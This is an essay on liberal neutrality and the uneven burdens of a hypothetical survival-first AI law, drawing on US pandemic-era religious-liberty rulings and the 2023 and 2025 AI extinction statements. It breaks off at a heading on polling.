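# Neutral reasons and uneven effects in survival-first AI policy

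## Neutral reasons and neutral effects

State neutrality is the principle that a government should not take sides between its citizens' views of what makes a life worth living. Philosophers call such a view, religious or secular, a conception of the good. A Benedictine monk has one, and so does a person who lives for mountaineering. Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) notes that supporters see the principle as an extension of religious tolerance, in which the state stays out of disputes about the good life as well as disputes about God. The idea was most popular in the 1970s and 1980s and has since lost many supporters.

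Neutrality's main rival is perfectionism. Perfectionists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), hold that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them. They usually conclude that the state may help people live better lives, for instance by subsidising the arts or taxing gambling.

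The case for neutrality often starts from what the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) called reasonable pluralism, the idea that in a free society, people who reason competently and in good faith will go on disagreeing about the good. Rawls and his followers concluded that those who use political power must justify it by reasons that citizens of differing convictions could accept, a requirement known as public reason. They disagree about what this requirement involves. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, distinguishes "consensus" theorists, who want all citizens to share the same reason, from "convergence" theorists, who require only that each citizen have some good reason of their own.

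A survival-first AI policy is one whose main stated reason is to prevent human extinction, loss of human control or mass death from artificial intelligence, ahead of other goals. Suppose a parliament forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain size until inspectors are confident that people can control it, and the only reason members give is that an uncontrolled model might kill everybody. The monk and the mountaineer can both accept that reason. So can an engineer who believes that building new minds is the best thing a person can do, because she must be alive to build them. But the law leaves the monk's life unchanged, while it stops the engineer from doing the work her life is centered on. The law's supporters will call it neutral and she will disagree. Both may be right, because they are talking about the law's reasons and she is talking about its effects.

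### What the word can mean

Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), lays out the options with a simple schema: with intentions I, the state adopts policy P, which it can expect to have effects E. One can ask for neutrality at any of these points, and "intentions" covers both the reason for a policy and its aim. That gives four versions:

- Neutrality of justification concerns the reason. A policy has it when the reasons for it do not rest on judging one conception of the good better than another.
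- Neutrality of aim concerns what lawmakers are trying to bring about. A policy has it when they do not mean it to make any conception of the good more or less successful.
- Neutrality of effect concerns what happens. A policy has it when, against a stated baseline, it does not leave some conceptions of the good better or worse placed than others.
- Neutrality of treatment is Patten's own addition and concerns the policy itself. The state accommodates rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever results.

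A conception of the good can "succeed" in two senses, by having many adherents or by being easy to live out. The imaginary AI law might leave as many people wanting to build new minds as before, but make it impossible for any of them to do so.

Justification and aim are closely related, and Bratu (2015), in *Liberale Neutralität*, treats them as one, because a state that can justify its aim to everybody can cite that aim as its reason. Tahzib keeps them separate. He imagines a wife who persuades her atheist husband to send their child to a religious school by giving a neutral reason, that the teaching is good, while her private hope that the child will become religious is not a neutral aim.

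The aim of a law is hard to know because a parliament has no single mind. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, whose approach Tahzib follows, would infer it from the law's wording, from what officials said about it in public, and from the setting in which they said it. "Justification" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the reasons officials gave or the best reasons available, whether or not anyone gave them. The difference could matter a good deal for AI. A government might ban large models to protect a favoured firm even though there is also a sound survival reason for the ban. If the best available reason is the one that counts, the law is neutral in its justification, and only asking about its aim would reveal the favouritism.

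Bratu finds two everyday pictures of a neutral party behind the dispute over reasons and effects. Switzerland is neutral because it stays out of the fight. A football referee has to make decisions, such as whether a player was offside, and she is neutral when her reading of the rules favours neither team. People who think of Switzerland tend to ask about the state's reasons, while people who think of the referee ask what the state's decisions do to each side.

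### Why Rawls gave up neutral effects

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls distinguished several senses of neutrality. A procedure is neutral if one can defend it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones such as impartiality and consistency. He did not claim this for his own theory, which starts from a substantive idea of citizens as free and equal. He claimed only neutrality of aim, within limits. The state must not set out to favour any particular doctrine, but it owes equal opportunity only to ways of life that respect the principles of justice, which excludes a community that depends on slavery.

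Rawls's theory is also neutral in its justification, at least in one sense. He asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". As *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains, the choosers do not know their own conceptions of the good, so the argument for the principles cannot assume that any such conception is true. To give them a motive for choosing, Rawls assumed they have an interest in developing two capacities, a sense of justice and the ability to have a conception of the good. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that this was less neutral than it looked, because it seemed to assume an individualist ideal on which the best thing for each person is to follow his own path unhindered. Communitarian and republican critics later accused the liberal state of a bias towards individualists. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal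 neutrality*, replied that they had misread the theory, though he thought they had raised real questions about culture that liberals had neglected.

Rawls wrote that political liberalism "abandons as impracticable" any neutrality of effect or influence. Whatever basic institutions a country has, they will influence which doctrines keep their followers over the generations. He thought it futile to try to counteract that influence, or even to measure it well enough for political purposes. Tahzib collects Rawls's admissions that public life may become excessively secular, and that schools meant only to prepare children for citizenship may in practice bring them up as liberals about everything. Rawls said such results may have to be accepted, "often with regret".

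The fact that something is impractical is a good reason not to demand it of a state, but it may not settle what neutrality means. Some liberals define neutrality in terms of justification simply because neutral effects are unrealistic, and Bratu objects to this. If the ordinary idea of a neutral state includes neutral effects and no state can deliver them, it would follow that no state is fully neutral.

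### The problem with good reasons

Most liberals nevertheless followed Rawls. In a passage that Bratu quotes, Charles Larmore holds that the state may intervene in an area of social life only if it has a neutrally justifiable goal that requires the intervention. He bases this on respect for persons, arguing that to coerce people for reasons they could reasonably reject is to treat them as objects. Larmore wants the principle of neutrality itself to have a neutral justification too, and Gaus, in *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, describes Larmore's criticism of John Stuart Mill on this point. Mill's rules for when the law may interfere are neutral between ways of life, but he defends them by appeal to the value of individuality, which many people dispute.

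Patten thinks neutrality does not require neutral reasons. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway for the partisan reason that it wants to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. His own objection to neutrality of justification and neutrality of aim is that both are too easy to satisfy.

An established church is one of the clearest examples of a non-neutral state. If legislators establish it because they believe its teachings, they fail both tests. But they may have no opinion about the teachings and simply expect more citizens to respect the state's authority if it ties itself to the majority religion. That reason involves no judgment that the religion is true or valuable, and its aim is effective government, so the state church passes both tests. Kramer describes a similar case, a country called Convivia that gives Buddhism official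 privileges because its rulers expect them to promote civic peace and public spirit. Citizens of any faith could share that reason, but the privileges still go to Buddhists.

Convivia is neutral in its reasons but favours Buddhism in its effects. Tahzib considers the objection that Convivia is simply neutral, since it may prefer peace and have no preference between religions. Tahzib compares this to the case of Alf, who is locked in a room with a banana and a pear and eats the banana because he badly needs potassium. One could say that Alf prefers potassium and has no preference between the fruits. Tahzib answers that there is plainly a sense in which Alf does prefer the banana, even if the potassium explains why.

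The Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz, a perfectionist, used a case like this to argue that people cannot mean neutrality of justification when they call a state neutral. He thought a neutral state would have to give everyone an equal ability to pursue and promote their ideals, and he doubted any state could. On Bratu's reading, this creates a problem for liberals, because if liberal states must be neutral and neutrality includes neutral effects, then liberal states must do something they cannot do.

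Hardly any law is neutral in its effects, as Patten shows with an argument about the basic liberties borrowed from Kymlicka. Dull and unpopular ways of life are less likely to survive where people are free to leave them than where people are locked into them. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people whose ideals require a lot of money. Liberals accept both results and do not think the losers deserve compensation, so they cannot believe in a general duty to produce neutral effects. This leaves them with a dilemma, because free speech is not neutral in its effects, but if only the reasons for a policy matter, even a state church can be neutral.

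The state church is a useful comparison for a survival-first policy. Its supporters had a reason that people of many faiths could accept, but that did not make the means fair to everyone. Survival may well be a better reason, yet a government that wants only to keep its citizens alive still has to choose how, and some methods will burden particular people much more than other methods would.

### Equal terms

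Patten escapes the dilemma by looking at the policy itself. A philanthropist with money for two worthy projects could divide it so that both succeed to the same degree, or she could give each the same amount. Neutrality of treatment requires the state to do something like the latter. It must accommodate each conception of the good as much as its rivals, whatever the results. If the state taxes the goods that one way of life requires at 15% and the goods that a rival requires at 25%, it treats the rival worse, even if officials think equally well of both and the tax does not change the popularity of either.

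Patten's best-known example is a playing field. A local authority that has always kept team sports off its land decides to let any group sign up to use it. Softball is very popular in the area, and cricket has hardly any fans. The softball players now have somewhere to play, while the cricketers have the same right to the field but too few people for a game, so the decision does very little for them. Patten still considers the decision neutral, because the authority offered the field to both groups on the same terms.

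Fire services show a different way of treating people equally. When a city sends a fire engine to a synagogue, it helps a religious institution, but it would do the same for a mosque or a squash club, and presumably all of them want the service. Patten calls this "generic entanglement", in which the state involves itself with goods that matter to all, or nearly all, conceptions of the good. He says the state can instead keep out and enforce general rules, as it does when it separates church and state, or help each group in its own way, with a skateboard park for some people and a swimming pool for others.

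Defenders of survival-first policy will naturally compare it to a fire engine. The comparison suits the protection itself, since protection from death is about as generic as a good can be, if we leave open for now whether survival is a reason that everyone shares. It suits the rules that provide the protection less well. A law against training large AI models is more like a fire code than a fire engine. A fire code that banned candles would make every building in the city safer, but it would burden the synagogue and the church much more than the squash club.

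The law can still be unfair even if it applies to everybody, monks included. Patten argues this with an example about lacrosse. A local authority puts a special tax on the sport, simply because lacrosse fans are keen enough to keep paying, and spends the money on public education. The rule is formally the same for everyone, since anyone who takes up lacrosse pays and anyone who gives it up does not. But it is unfair because it denies the fans what Patten calls a fair opportunity for self-determination, meaning the chance to live by the conception of the good they actually hold. An income tax also leaves people with less money for their projects, but it does so whatever their projects are.

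The lacrosse tax singles out an activity that has no essential connection with the tax's purpose. The AI law is easier to defend because the activity it targets, training large models, is what creates the danger in the parliament's view. That defence is only as strong as the evidence for the danger, and it is weaker if a milder law would have worked.

For Patten, neutrality is a reason with real weight, but weightier reasons can override it. It weighs most in matters such as religion, sexuality and family, where people may feel bound by their commitments in a way they do not with a pastime such as lacrosse. A policy that takes away a fair opportunity to honour religious commitments needs a compelling purpose and must be the least burdensome way of achieving it. Judges have faced a related question about neutral laws that happen to restrict worship. Patten also holds that the state does not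 owe neutral treatment to a conception of the good that is hostile to other people's self-determination.

There are two opposing criticisms. The first, which Patten raises himself, is that equal terms can amount to indifference. Someone who watches a bully beat a weaker person can hardly claim to have stayed neutral. Patten answers that people are responsible for their own ideals and, if they have a fair share of resources, cannot complain of unfairness when an unpopular ideal does badly. He admits that this answer depends on a larger, disputed view that justice is about fair shares of resources rather than equal success in life.

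The other criticism is that neutrality of treatment misses some obvious favouritism. Tahzib's examples, taken from the political theorist Chiara Cordelli, are the crucifixes in Italian courtrooms and the taxpayer-funded chaplain who opens each session of the US Senate with a prayer. These barely reduce anybody's opportunities, yet they look far from neutral. Patten has since replied that fairness includes fair access to the state's symbols. Tahzib objects that this reasoning applies too widely. If a public Christmas tree reduces the opportunities of people who are not Christians, then an advertisement for careers in the National Health Service reduces the opportunities of everyone who would rather work elsewhere.

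### Should effects count after all?

A minority of philosophers think Rawls gave up on effects too quickly. Tahzib points out that a state's inability to guarantee exactly equal effects does not show that every effect is compatible with neutrality. He thinks citizens have a complaint about their country's neutrality if its institutions make it extremely hard for them to live by their convictions, however good everybody's reasons were, and he doubts that regretting this effect is enough.

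The philosopher Simon Clarke, whom Tahzib quotes, defends a version in which state action should not give some people greater opportunities than others to pursue their ideals. This is much less demanding than requiring equal success. The state does not have to keep the number of Catholics or atheists constant, and a faith has no claim on the state merely because it has lost members in open argument.

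Bratu argues that every act of the state restricts somebody's freedom, because it either commands or forbids something or spends money that people had to hand over in tax. A state that respects freedom must therefore be able to justify each act to every citizen, so it always owes them neutrality of justification. She bases the concern for neutral effects on equality of opportunity. People can hardly regard their lives as good if they have no chance to do what they think valuable, so a state that wants to give them equal chances of a good life has to consider how its actions affect those chances.

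Two qualifications make this duty manageable. First, opportunity is cumulative, so one has to judge the state's actions together, and a law may set one citizen back if another law makes up for it. Second, the duty holds only where no good reason counts against it. One good reason is that the conception in question denies freedom to others. Another is cost. A state that has favoured one religion for centuries might bankrupt itself building temples and monuments until every other outlook was equally visible, and the people who hold those outlooks would rather have schools and roads. Even then, Bratu says, the state should do what it can afford. Officials might at least speak publicly in favour of a plural society.

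This is probably the most useful account for policy, because it gives people disadvantaged by a law some recourse without giving them a veto. The engineer could not block the AI law by pointing to the burden it places on her, but she could ask what the state was doing elsewhere to make up for it, and the state would be obliged to answer.

Tahzib proposes a "pluralist" neutrality, on which a state is more or less neutral according to its reasons, aims and effects together. He adapts an analogy with marriage from the philosopher Andrew Lister. Two spouses may agree to use only reasons that both accept, but if every decision suits the husband, it is hard to say that they are acting together. Tahzib offers this as the best analysis of what neutrality is but does not endorse it as an ideal, since he is a perfectionist. He also does not say how to weigh the three parts, so his theory cannot give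 an overall score to a policy with impeccable reasons and very uneven effects. That makes policies hard to rank, but a person living under one learns more from hearing which part went wrong than from hearing a single verdict.

Arneson, who calls his paper an autopsy, would give up the search altogether. He thinks no defender of neutrality would really want to defend neutrality of effect, and he was among those who used the state church example against neutrality of justification. He also argues against the more basic idea that a state does wrong when it supports a way of life because it is worthwhile. If opera is valuable and the state subsidizes it from a windfall, at no cost to taxpayers, who has a complaint? Patten answers that lovers of musicals might. If the subsidy draws away part of the audience for musicals, tickets could become more expensive and the shows worse. He grants that a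 modest subsidy could be defensible on balance if it kept opera from disappearing. But he insists that the subsidy would still be a little unfair, and that the state's reason to be neutral would still count against it, even if other reasons outweighed that one.

Even if Arneson were entirely right, the engineer would have a case. She could no longer object that the state had accommodated her ideal less than the monk's, but she could still say that she bore more than her share of the burden of keeping everybody safe. A perfectionist can understand that objection about fairness as well as anyone.

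### Losses by age, wealth or country

Arguments about neutrality concern conceptions of the good, but many of the losses that a survival-first policy causes have nothing to do with those conceptions. Suppose the AI law requires safety paperwork that costs every company the same fixed sum. The cost may force a small company to close while barely affecting a large one, even if the owners of both attend the same church and want the same things from life. This is an uneven effect between groups, meaning a difference in gains or losses by age, wealth, country, firm or political power.

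The two kinds of unevenness call for different arguments. A person who loses because of her conception of the good can object that the state has made it harder to live as she thinks one should. The owner of the small company objects that he is carrying too much of a common burden, and judging his objection requires a view about how such burdens should be shared. A law can be neutral between conceptions of the good and still burden him very unfairly. Conversely, a rule that closed every building where people sing together might burden rich and poor equally but weigh heavily on those who believe that God requires them to sing.

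The border is not sharp. Bratu counts the distribution of resources as part of neutrality of effect, because money affects anyone's chance of living by their convictions. She is right about money's effect, but if every loss of income is a breach of neutrality, the term no longer distinguishes people whose religion or vocation is at stake, and Patten has good reasons for thinking that harm to these can be graver. Where a group is also a community of belief, one law can be uneven in both ways, and both complaints deserve an answer.

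### The baseline

Whether a policy helps or harms someone depends on the baseline it is compared with, and a different baseline can reverse the answer. Bratu gives the example of a state that has supported religion A for centuries and given religion B nothing, and now adopts a constitutional rule against supporting any religion. The table gives invented figures for a case of this kind, in which A's churches received 10 million a year over the past hundred years and B's received nothing.

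| Baseline | Religion A | Religion B | Who has a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present | Loses 10 million a year | Loses nothing | A |
| A state that supports no religion from now on | Receives nothing, as expected | Receives nothing, as expected | Nobody |
| A just starting point, with equal support from the beginning | Still has what a billion bought | Has had nothing | B, because the rule does too little |

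The law is the same in every row. The present is a convenient baseline, but using it assumes people are entitled to keep whatever they have now, including what they gained from earlier favouritism. Tahzib considers a Britain in which 60% of people are Christian, 25% atheist, 5% Muslim and 2% Hindu. With equal numbers as the baseline, the state would apparently have to aim for as many Hindus as Christians.

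Bratu's solution is to take equal opportunity here and now as the standard. Ending support for A then counts as a first step towards fairness, whatever A's members have grown used to. Tahzib is wary of this move because equal opportunity then provides the whole moral justification, and the word "neutrality" adds nothing. That is a fair point about the concept, but it matters less to someone judging a particular law, who mainly needs to know which standard people are using and why.

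The effects of a survival-first policy depend on whether we compare it with the present or with what would happen without it. In the church case, where a state considers ending a subsidy, these comparisons give much the same result, because without the new rule the payments would continue. But supporters of the AI law believe that without it the present will not last. The engineer only loses compared with the present, but she may be better off than in a future where she might well have died along with everyone else. She would still gain less than the monk, who gets the same safety and gives up nothing for it, so the effect is uneven even if both gain.

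The size of those gains depends on how likely the disaster was, so much of what looks like disagreement about fairness may be disagreement about the odds. People who think the danger was remote will see a law that takes something from the engineer and gives little to anybody, while people who think disaster was likely will see a law that saved them from it, and may find it strange to compare how much each person gained or lost.

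### Four questions

These distinctions come down to four questions that one can put to any policy of this kind.

1. Does the reason for the policy depend on a view of the good? If it does, the policy lacks neutrality of justification. If it does not, one should still look at the wording of the law and at what officials said about it, in case the aim was to favour somebody.
2. Does the policy treat people on equal terms? A rule that is formally the same for all may still single out an activity that only some people care about. What matters then is whether that activity is the source of the danger, and whether a less burdensome rule would have done.
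3. Who gains and who loses, and against which baseline? The answer should keep losses to conceptions of the good apart from losses to groups, and it should say how likely the disaster would be without the policy.
4. Does anyone offset the loss? The state might compensate the losers, grant an exemption, set a date on which the rule ends, or help them in some other way. If it could do one of these things at a bearable cost and does none of them, the losers have a fair complaint, even if they accept the reason for the policy completely.

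## Pandemic limits on worship: a life-saving rule and its unequal burden

In 2020 governors across the United States limited the number of people who could meet for worship, to slow the spread of COVID-19. Catholics, Orthodox Jews and atheists could all accept the reason, since any of them might catch the disease and die of it. But the limits restricted only people who attended services. Congregations sued. The Supreme Court at first let such limits stand, but within a year it was blocking them. The justices disagreed about how to apply a rule from a 1990 case about peyote use.

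### The peyote case

Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation, which fired them for taking peyote at a Native American Church ceremony. Oregon then refused them unemployment benefits because they had lost their jobs through "misconduct". Possessing peyote was a felony there, even for religious use. The two men argued that they were entitled to an exemption under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "prohibiting the free exercise" of religion.

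The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, agreed that a state may not ban an act, such as bowing down before a golden calf, just because people do it for religious reasons. But he held that if the burden on religion is "merely the incidental effect" of a valid law that applies to everybody, the state does not have to exempt believers. Scalia compared this to a general tax, which does not violate the freedom of the press just because publishers have to pay it.

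Under this rule, judges consider a law's aim and whether it applies to everyone, but disregard its uneven effects. Scalia pointed out that courts do not apply their strictest review to a race-neutral law merely because it disadvantages one race more than another, and he wanted the same for religion. He also admitted that uncommon religious practices would do worse if believers had to ask legislatures for exemptions, and called this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government".

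Scalia's reasons were largely practical. Under a test dating from 1963, a state needed a "compelling" interest before it could substantially burden a religious practice. Scalia thought that anyone who took this test seriously would have to consider exemptions from taxes, compulsory vaccination, child labour laws and much else. Judges could limit these claims only by deciding which practices were central to a faith, which he thought they should not do. If they refused to decide, a state would need as strong a reason to stop people throwing rice at church weddings as to stop them marrying in church. According to the Pew Research Center, he also expected different judges to reach inconsistent results.

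Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but rejected the rule. She argued that a law forbidding something a person does as an act of worship prohibits that person's worship, even if it forbids everyone else to do the same thing. Congress accepted her argument for counting a law's effects.

The ruling also contained an exception that became important in the pandemic. If a state already has a system for excusing individuals from a rule, it needs a compelling reason to refuse to excuse people for religious hardship. Unemployment offices, for example, already asked whether a person had "good cause" for leaving a job. Scalia saw no similar system in Oregon's drug law. He treated it as an across-the-board ban, although it let people possess controlled drugs on prescription.

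### What Congress did about it

Congress replied in 1993 with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. Its findings, in the U.S. Code's *Religious Freedom Restoration* (2022), state that "neutral" laws may burden religion "as surely as laws intended to interfere" with it. Under the Act, the government may substantially burden a person's religious exercise, even through a rule that applies to everybody, only if it can show that applying the burden "to the person" furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so.

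The phrase "to the person" makes the test much harder to pass. To refuse Smith and Black an exemption, a government would have to explain why it needed to apply drug laws to this ceremony and why no milder rule would work. Showing only that drug laws save lives would not be enough. If the government failed, the worshippers would get an exemption and the law would stay in force for everyone else. The test is close to the one Patten proposes for policies that restrict religious commitments.

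Peyote users got a more direct remedy in 1994, when Congress amended a statute on Native American religion, the *Act of August 11, 1978*. The amendment made it lawful for an "Indian" to use, possess or transport peyote for traditional ceremonies, but peyote remained illegal for other purposes. The exemption shows how little a government may have to give up to relieve a severe burden, though it also created a new distinction between Indians and others who might want to worship in this way.

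Congress meant the 1993 Act to bind the states too, but the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress lacked the power to do so, and in 2000 Congress removed the states from the text. The governors' pandemic orders were state measures, so the congregations had to rely on the Constitution. Under *Smith*, they had to show that the orders were not really neutral or did not really apply to everybody.

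### Concert halls or supermarkets

California's guidelines in May 2020 limited worship to 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. A Pentecostal church near San Diego asked the Supreme Court to block the limit before Pentecost Sunday, and the Court refused by five votes to four. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2020) explained his vote by comparing a service with a lecture, a concert, a film or a football match. Large groups sit close together for a long time at all of these events, and California restricted the others at least as severely as worship. It was more lenient with grocery stores, banks and laundromats, where people do not linger in crowds.

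Roberts added that elected officials need especially broad latitude where the science is uncertain, and that judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. No other justice joined his opinion, but it became very influential. Blackman (2021), in *The Essential Free Exercise Clause*, treats the "South Bay standard" as a distinct phase of the pandemic litigation.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent used a different list of activities. California had no 25% cap for factories, offices, restaurants, shopping malls, hair salons or cannabis dispensaries, and the church had offered to follow the same distancing and hygiene rules as those businesses. Kavanaugh accepted that California had a compelling interest in fighting the disease, but he wanted a compelling reason for treating the church differently from the businesses. He also noted that the state could remove the difference by imposing reasonable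 caps on everyone, which would have met his demand for equal treatment without letting more people into the church.

By November, Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who died in September, on the Supreme Court. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, was designating areas with rising infections as red or orange zones and limiting worship services to 10 people in red zones and 25 in orange ones. A Catholic diocese and an Orthodox Jewish organisation, Agudath Israel, challenged the limits. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the Court blocked them by a 5–4 vote.

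The majority agreed that slowing the disease was "unquestionably" a compelling interest but objected to the means. In a red zone, "essential" businesses, which the state defined to include acupuncturists, campgrounds and microelectronics plants, could admit as many people as they liked. In an orange zone, even non-essential businesses could set their own limits. Most of the affected churches could seat at least 500 people, and two could seat more than 1,000. The applicants had followed the health guidance for months without an outbreak, and the state could have tied attendance to the size of the building.

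The opinion also noted that a Catholic who watches Mass on television cannot take communion, and that some Orthodox Jewish observances require people to attend in person. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that some Orthodox services need a quorum of ten men, so a cap of ten might exclude every woman. A person whose faith consists mainly of private prayer would have lost far less. The burden was therefore uneven among religious people as well as between religious and secular people.

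Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the majority had compared worship with the wrong things. New York had closed cinemas, concert venues and sports arenas, so it was treating churches better than the places that most resembled them. She pointed out that people do not gather in a bicycle repair shop to sing and talk for an hour. The lower court had found that the rules rested on science, and Sotomayor accused her colleagues of playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials. Roberts thought the caps seemed "unduly restrictive", and he dissented only because Cuomo had since moved the applicants into a less restricted zone.

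The last of the three cases, the Supreme Court's *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), concerned a California rule that no more than three households could gather in a private home for any purpose. People who wanted to hold larger religious meetings at home asked the Court to stop the state from enforcing the limit, and they won, again by five votes to four. The unsigned majority opinion set a general rule that a regulation is not neutral and generally applicable if it treats "any comparable secular activity" better than religious exercise, even if it treats other secular activities just as badly as religious exercise or worse.

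Judges decide which activities are comparable by looking at the state's reason for the rule. California wanted to prevent infection, so they compared how risky the activities were, not why people gathered. California let more than three households mix in hair salons, shops, cinemas and indoor restaurants. It therefore had to show that worship at home was more dangerous than these activities even with the same precautions, or that no less restrictive measure would work.

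Justice Elena Kagan answered that the obvious comparison was with secular gatherings in homes, which California also limited to three households. She wrote that the law does not require a state to treat "apples and watermelons" equally. Even compared with shops, homes were riskier, according to uncontradicted testimony from the state's public health experts. People talk for longer at social gatherings, houses are smaller and have worse ventilation, and guests are less likely to wear masks or keep their distance.

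### Who decides what is essential?

In *Smith* the main issue was whether a state had singled out religion. By *Tandon* it was whether the state had treated any activity of similar risk better, and a state could fail this test without being hostile to religion. Judges still considered the state's reason, but mainly to decide which activities to compare. Cuomo's remarks about Orthodox Jews might have been evidence of a hostile aim, but the majority in the New York case said the caps were not neutral even if one ignored the remarks.

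The majority had the better argument about New York. Even without comparing churches to other places, it is hard to believe that an eleventh person in a 1,000-seat church was a serious danger. California's rule for homes was much easier to defend, because it covered prayer meetings and birthday parties alike and the evidence about homes was uncontradicted. After *Tandon*, a prayer group of four households could get around the limit but a book club of the same size could not, so a ruling made in the name of neutrality introduced new unequal treatment.

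Everyone on the Court accepted that the governors were entitled to save lives. But that did not settle which activities should continue, because keeping anything open meant accepting some infections in exchange for the value of what people did there. Almost everyone needs food, so a grocery store is essential on nearly any conception of the good, but it is harder to say this of acupuncture. Gorsuch remarked of New York's list, "Who knew public health would so perfectly align with secular convenience?" He thought the state had judged worship to matter less. Sotomayor's reply was about risk. It works well for liquor stores, where customers come and go, but less well for factories, where people spend all day together and which Cuomo himself had said contributed to the spread. A state may have excellent reasons to keep factories open, but those reasons depend on how much it values production,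 and a devout Catholic may value Mass more.

So a rule can have a neutral justification while its exceptions do not. The imaginary parliament that banned large AI models to save everyone's life might exempt military laboratories and drug companies. Safety would justify those exemptions only if their models were less dangerous. Otherwise, members would have to argue separately that defence and medicine are worth a risk that the engineer's work is not.

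Exceptions also make it harder to refuse further exceptions. The Supreme Court is now considering how far this goes in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026). Catholic preschools want to join Colorado's publicly funded preschool programme while admitting only families who support Catholic beliefs, including those on sex and gender. They argue that Colorado cannot call its equal-opportunity rule general when it lets other preschools favour low-income families or children with disabilities. Colorado answers that these preferences are consistent with its anti-discrimination rules. The Court declined to consider overruling *Smith*, but a win for the preschools could narrow it further, as Lindsay Whitehurst and Michael Kunzelman of the Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026). If the preschools win, lawmakers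 who want a rule to survive in court will have a reason to allow very few exceptions, which could make the rule harsher for everyone else.

### When an exemption is enough

The injunction lifted the fixed caps on the New York congregations' services but left the zones and theatre closures in place, so the congregations got relief without the state giving up its pandemic policy. Exemptions are attractive in an emergency because they relieve people who bear an unusual burden while the rule goes on protecting everybody.

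How well exemptions work depends on how the danger grows with the number of people exempted. A few peyote ceremonies have little effect on the drug trade, but a larger congregation adds somewhat to the spread of a virus, including among people who were never near the church. The Supreme Court once refused to exempt an Amish employer from Social Security taxes because many other people could have made similar objections, and the tax system could not have functioned if all of them were exempted. With a technology that could kill everyone, even one exemption might be too many. If the parliament is right that one uncontrolled model could do this, it cannot safely let the engineer train hers just because the law burdens her heavily. It could still offset her loss in another way, such as compensation.

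### Limits of the precedent

The rulings interpret one country's constitution, which gives religion special protection. New York closed concert halls entirely, and a musician who lived for performing could not have used the Free Exercise Clause to reopen them. Neutrality between conceptions of the good is meant to cover her too, though. The three rulings were also emergency orders, and Kavanaugh stressed in the New York case that the Court was granting temporary relief and had not finally decided the merits.

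The other difference is that the pandemic was already happening. When the Court ruled on New York's caps, COVID-19 had killed more than 250,000 Americans, and the state's average daily new cases had risen from about 700 at the end of the summer to over 4,800. Officials could see where infections were rising, and Cuomo changed the zones eight times in about five weeks. The diocese could point to months of services without an outbreak. Gorsuch could argue that the deference Roberts showed in May, when the disease was new, had expired by November because people had learned so much since.

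A government trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record to learn from, so it cannot easily prove, as *Tandon* would require, that milder measures would fail. The people it restricts cannot prove that they are safe either, because a first disaster would also follow years without one. The outcome may therefore depend mostly on who bears the burden of proof. Roberts would have trusted the officials for as long as the uncertainty lasted, which could be a very long time in the case of executive emergency power over AI.

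## The extinction statements of 2023 and 2025: is survival a reason everyone shares?

None of the justices in the pandemic cases denied that saving lives was a good reason for the governors to act. Campaigners worried about AI have tried to establish similar common ground about human extinction by collecting signatures from people who agree on little else. Two of the best-known statements are a single sentence from 2023 about how seriously to take the risk and a 2025 call for a ban.

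### What people signed

The Center for AI Safety published the earlier text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023. Its signatories say that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not say how big the risk is, what governments should do or who should bear the burden.

The signatories included people building the technology, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, as did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

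People who sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, ask for much more. They want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and building it has "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

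The text leaves open who would enforce the ban, how anyone would establish that scientists agree, and whether "public" means one country's public or the world's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one attempt to fill in such details with a treaty.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American populist right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported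 that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major American AI companies but did not expect them to sign. Three of them had agreed in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and their companies had gone on building more capable models.

The statements also give different reasons. The 2023 sentence mentions only extinction, while the 2025 preamble lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost freedoms, dignity, national security and, last, extinction. The condition about public buy-in goes beyond survival, because a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it.

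### What pollsters asked

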